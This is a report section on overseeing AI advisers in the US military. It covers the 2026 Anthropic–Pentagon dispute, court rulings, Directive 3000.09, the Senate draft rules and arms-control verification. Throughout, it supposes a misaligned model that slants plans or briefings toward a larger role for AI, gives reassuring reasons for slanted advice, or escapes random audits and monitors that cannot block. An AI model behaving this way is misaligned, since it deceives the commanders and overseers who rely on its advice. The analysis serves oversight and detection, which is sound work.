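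The limits still help, because an assistant that can't alter the database or contact other headquarters leaves the original evidence intact, but somebody has to look at that evidence. An officer who checks a plan by asking the assistant to summarise the reports behind it has not really checked it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* lists two versions of this problem as hazards: people using AI outputs without independent verification, and monitoring data that only automated tools have filtered before a person sees it. An assistant's good record can worsen this problem. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more errors of over-reliance with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

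A partial remedy is to have a few officers work from the original reports, with a different model or none. They could write one plan before seeing the assistant's, so that the commander has at least one option the assistant did not shape. They could also check a random tenth of the assistant's plans. If they recognise half of the slanted plans they check, each slanted plan has a 5% chance of being caught. An assistant that slanted 30 plans would then have about a 79% chance of being caught at least once, assuming the checks are independent. A single slanted plan would probably go unnoticed, so the officers should check every plan with irreversible effects.

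A second team relying on the same faulty records would repeat the mistake, as at Minab, so the officers would sometimes have to count the ammunition at a depot themselves.

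## Military AI rules and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A headquarters can decide what its AI assistant may read, change and send. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over whether the company that supplies the model may also set limits. The dispute led to a ban on Anthropic's products and two conflicting court rulings.

### What Anthropic's terms excluded

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than ordinary customers get. They could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

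Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms. It could not see what military users typed, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. If officers had broken the terms, the company might never have found out. For the same reason, it could not have noticed if Claude had started to slant its advice.

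In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers. In his new AI strategy, he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

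### From the ultimatum to the ban

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because they treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

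Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that companies doing business with the military could not do any business with Anthropic. The war with Iran began a day later, when Claude was still in use inside Maven.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning his under secretary for research, Emil Michael, was still negotiating contract wording with Amodei and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The NNSA, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, also told its teams to pause NNSA-funded work that used Anthropic's AI. Yet by mid-April senior White House officials were discussing how to work with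 Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled in the case about the first law on 27 August. That law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if an adversary might use its products to sabotage or subvert them. Lin found no reasonable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had no power to bar defence contractors from all dealings with it. She added that the Pentagon remains free to choose another supplier.

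The second case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and went to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court cited the war in declining to suspend the label while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the label two to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not because of Anthropic's support for regulating AI, which was nearly the opposite of what Lin had found. Judge Karen LeCraft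 Henderson dissented. She had called the label "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to do so. Morse expects it to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In early December, the label under the 2018 law was still in place, despite Lin's ruling against the wider ban.

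Part of the argument in court was about whether anyone can trust a language model in a weapons system. Michael's memo justifying the label warned that Claude was a "black box" that could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the September majority, used the same phrase at the May hearing, and Katsas called the model unpredictable. These worries about misalignment are fair but not specific to Anthropic. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Replacing Claude therefore removes a supplier the Pentagon distrusts but does not solve the problem of hidden biases. It also leaves the military with one fewer independent model to check the others against.

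Michael also warned that Claude might "drift" during a war. According to the evidence before Lin, a deployed model does not change by itself. To change it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, and the Pentagon and cloud companies compare each replacement's answers with a baseline and with human answers before approving it. Such tests are better at finding an unreliable model than one that is misaligned only in certain contexts.

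### Should a supplier limit lawful military use?

The Pentagon's main argument is that those who make decisions about war should be accountable for them. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary, but nobody elected Anthropic. If the company can forbid a lawful use of its AI, it has some control over military operations without being responsible for the results.

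According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack from a swarm of drones could hardly wait for the company to answer. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of mission-critical AI reserves control over lawful uses.

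The Pentagon's spokesman also said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If so, keeping Anthropic's exclusions of these uses might have hardly restricted the military. But the two sides could still have disagreed, in the middle of an operation, about whether a particular use was excluded.

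Anthropic's case rests largely on reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits came from knowing how the models behave and where they fail, and that the company was not second-guessing military expertise. Anthropic thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The company also argued that existing law did not anticipate AI-enabled surveillance, so allowing any "lawful" use would permit too much. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

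Anthropic has a good point about reliability, because a model can be bad at a lawful task. Suppose a model identifies enemy vehicles correctly 98% of the time. Over 5,000 attacks, it would pick the wrong vehicle about 100 times. A lawyer can say whether an attack on an enemy vehicle is permitted, but needs the developer or a tester to provide the model's error rate. That is not enough reason to give the developer the final decision, because it could share its evidence with military testers and let them set the limit. A limit based on reliability should end once a better model passes the tests.

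Besides questioning reliability, Anthropic said that removing the limits would contradict its values, and no test result would change that. The Pentagon's argument about accountability is stronger against this second objection, though a company may still decline the work, as Thayer accepts. Lin accepts that the Pentagon may buy elsewhere, so the two sides could have parted on those terms without a lawsuit.

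Keeping Anthropic's exclusions would have done little to protect against a misaligned AI adviser. They did not cover systems that summarise intelligence or suggest targets for a person to approve, which is how the Pentagon describes Maven. The Pentagon could therefore have used a version of Claude that slanted every summary without breaking Anthropic's terms.

### What American rules require

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires a review of such weapons and "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the directive has never clearly defined what level is appropriate. The directive also does not require a person to approve each attack.

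The January 2026 strategy, by contrast, leaves limits on military AI to the law and the military itself. Hegseth headed one part of it "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Under its contract clause, a supplier that knows of a weakness can still report it but can no longer write a limit into the contract.

Congress has moved more slowly. The defence act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including systems that might match human abilities across most tasks. The committee can recommend safeguards, but the act did not impose any on such systems.

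The draft act for 2027 is more ambitious. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules that largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted them. Under the committee's text, autonomous weapons and military AI would have to:

- let human operators supervise, intervene and end an operation, with a fail-safe way to take manual control;
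- give those operators enough data to monitor what the system is doing;
- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets;
- pass tests in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts.

The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The text forbids the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill to forbid the use of AI in choosing nuclear targets, but the text does not include that ban. In the same text, the committee urges the military to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it was not trying to slow the military down.

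The effectiveness of these rules would depend on testing by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office would lose two thirds of its budget under the Pentagon's latest request. The rules are not yet law. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the act, but only the committee had approved the Senate's, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Congress had not enacted a final text by early December.

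### The Super Intelligence Office

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the Chief Digital and AI Office, the Pentagon office that runs Maven, became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, explains that the new name marks no technical advance and changes no regulation. The office says its programmes and partnerships continue as before.

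It has become harder to see who is responsible for them. The office's website used to describe its priorities and structure, but now lists only its head and his deputy. In November the Pentagon would not say who directs the Maven programme. An anonymous source told Vincent that the director the Pentagon had appointed in August no longer held the job and that several other senior posts were empty.

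An officer who notices that Maven's recommendations all lean the same way needs to know whom to tell, and that person needs the authority to pull the logs. The Pentagon may well have given somebody this job internally, but members of Congress and people outside the military can't press that official for an explanation without knowing who it is.

### Agreements between states

In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping made a statement on human control of nuclear weapons. It was purely political, with no inspections and no penalty for breaking it. The arms control writer Getto says in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade* (2026) that the Trump administration has since rolled it back, but does not say how. Getto still considers the statement a promising start for an agreement among more countries.

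In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command and control, but its resolutions do not bind states. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a binding rule.

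### Which misaligned systems would these rules catch?

The table shows whether each rule or proposal would help people notice or stop a misaligned system in each of three jobs.

| Rule or proposal | Adviser to leaders or commanders | Weapons designer | Commander of automated forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (in force) | No | Only if a review of the finished weapon exposes the flaw | Partly, by requiring human judgment |
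| January 2026 AI strategy (in force) | No | No | No; it removes suppliers' limits |
| Anthropic's two exclusions (rejected by the Pentagon) | No | No | On paper, but Anthropic could not enforce them |
| Senate draft for 2027 (pending) | Partly, through records and incident reports | Partly, through realistic tests | Yes, if operators can really intervene |
| US–China statement of 2024 (not binding) | No | No | Only for nuclear use |

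Most of these rules apply when somebody uses force. Lawmakers understandably started there, because a launch is a single event with terrible consequences and they can specify who must decide on it. Such rules are harder to write for advice, which consists of thousands of small choices about what to mention, and for research, which goes on for years before there is anything to fire.

The gap is clearest in the nuclear rules. If a misaligned system wrote a briefing that persuaded a president that an attack was under way, and the president then ordered a launch, the order would comply with both the Senate's ban and the 2024 statement because a human made the decision. Gillibrand's proposal would also cover the choice of targets, but not the briefing.

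The Senate's central record of incidents is the most promising provision against a misaligned adviser, although it seems to be intended for malfunctions. Suppose ten headquarters use the same model and each notices two errors in a year. At one headquarters, both errors favour giving AI systems a larger role. If errors were equally likely to point either way, this would happen by chance 25% of the time, so nobody there would have much reason to suspect the model. A central office that found 18 of the 20 errors favouring a larger role for AI would have far stronger evidence of a slant, because chance would produce at least 18 only about 0.02% of the time. The record would have to include errors in advice as well as in weapons, and it would miss any slant that looked like sound judgement to everyone who read the advice.

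Military AI rules cover weapons design least. The nuclear laboratories belong to the Department of Energy, so a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons does not govern how they use AI in research. Even inside the Pentagon, reviewers mostly examine the finished system. They may learn how a weapon performed in trials without learning which parts an AI system designed or whether any engineer can explain them. A requirement to record both would take little effort and would show reviewers which parts to examine more closely.

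Getto argues for rules that cover AI advice more fully. He wants a person to approve any lethal or escalatory action and AI kept out of nuclear command entirely. He also wants AI systems to explain each recommendation in readable terms before anyone acts on it. Investigators would have records they could audit, and experts with security clearances would have access to the models' internal decision-making.

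The audit would help most against misalignment, because it would let investigators compare many recommendations. Explanations are less dependable, because a model can give reassuring reasons for slanted advice, as the bonus experiment by So and Imas suggests. Access to a model's internals could in principle settle such cases, but researchers can't yet read them reliably.

### Arms control and the problem of checking

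Domestic rules may not last if each government suspects that its rival has none. In June 2026 two researchers at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory argued in a position paper, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, that nuclear treaties worked because both sides gained from limiting the weapons that made a crisis most dangerous. Diplomats know how to negotiate such limits, but they need AI researchers to define which military uses of AI are destabilising and to invent ways of checking that a country has given them up.

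The paper acknowledges that AI differs greatly from nuclear weapons. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. Software also doesn't need the large, visible facilities that warheads require. Nuclear technology changed over decades, but AI may advance so quickly that a treaty covers an outdated generation of systems by the time negotiators finish it.

Verification is the most serious difficulty. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. Both governments could trust this physical measurement because their own experts could check it. No comparable measurement exists for AI. Methods for examining the inside of a neural network are still too immature for experts to agree on what they show, let alone for rival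 governments to accept the results.

A treaty requiring human approval before a drone fires would depend heavily on trust. Two drones with identical hardware could run different software, so that only one requires approval. Even if an inspector saw that a drone required it, the owner could change the software that evening. A ban on misaligned systems would be even harder to verify, because a government often can't tell whether its own systems are misaligned.

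Some limits would be easier to check because they concern physical objects or how people are organised. Governments could agree to keep drones of a certain range away from a border, or to staff nuclear command posts with people whom inspectors could meet. These limits would reduce what a model could do, though they would not reveal its goals.

The paper accepts that the time for formal AI arms control may not have come, and it points to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of agreed cuts. During the Cold War, rivals used them to make accidents and false alarms less likely. The United States and China could, for instance, warn each other about a type of failure that nearly caused one of their systems to attack. Neither would have to reveal how its models work, and each would have a reason to listen, because its own models may well have the same fault.
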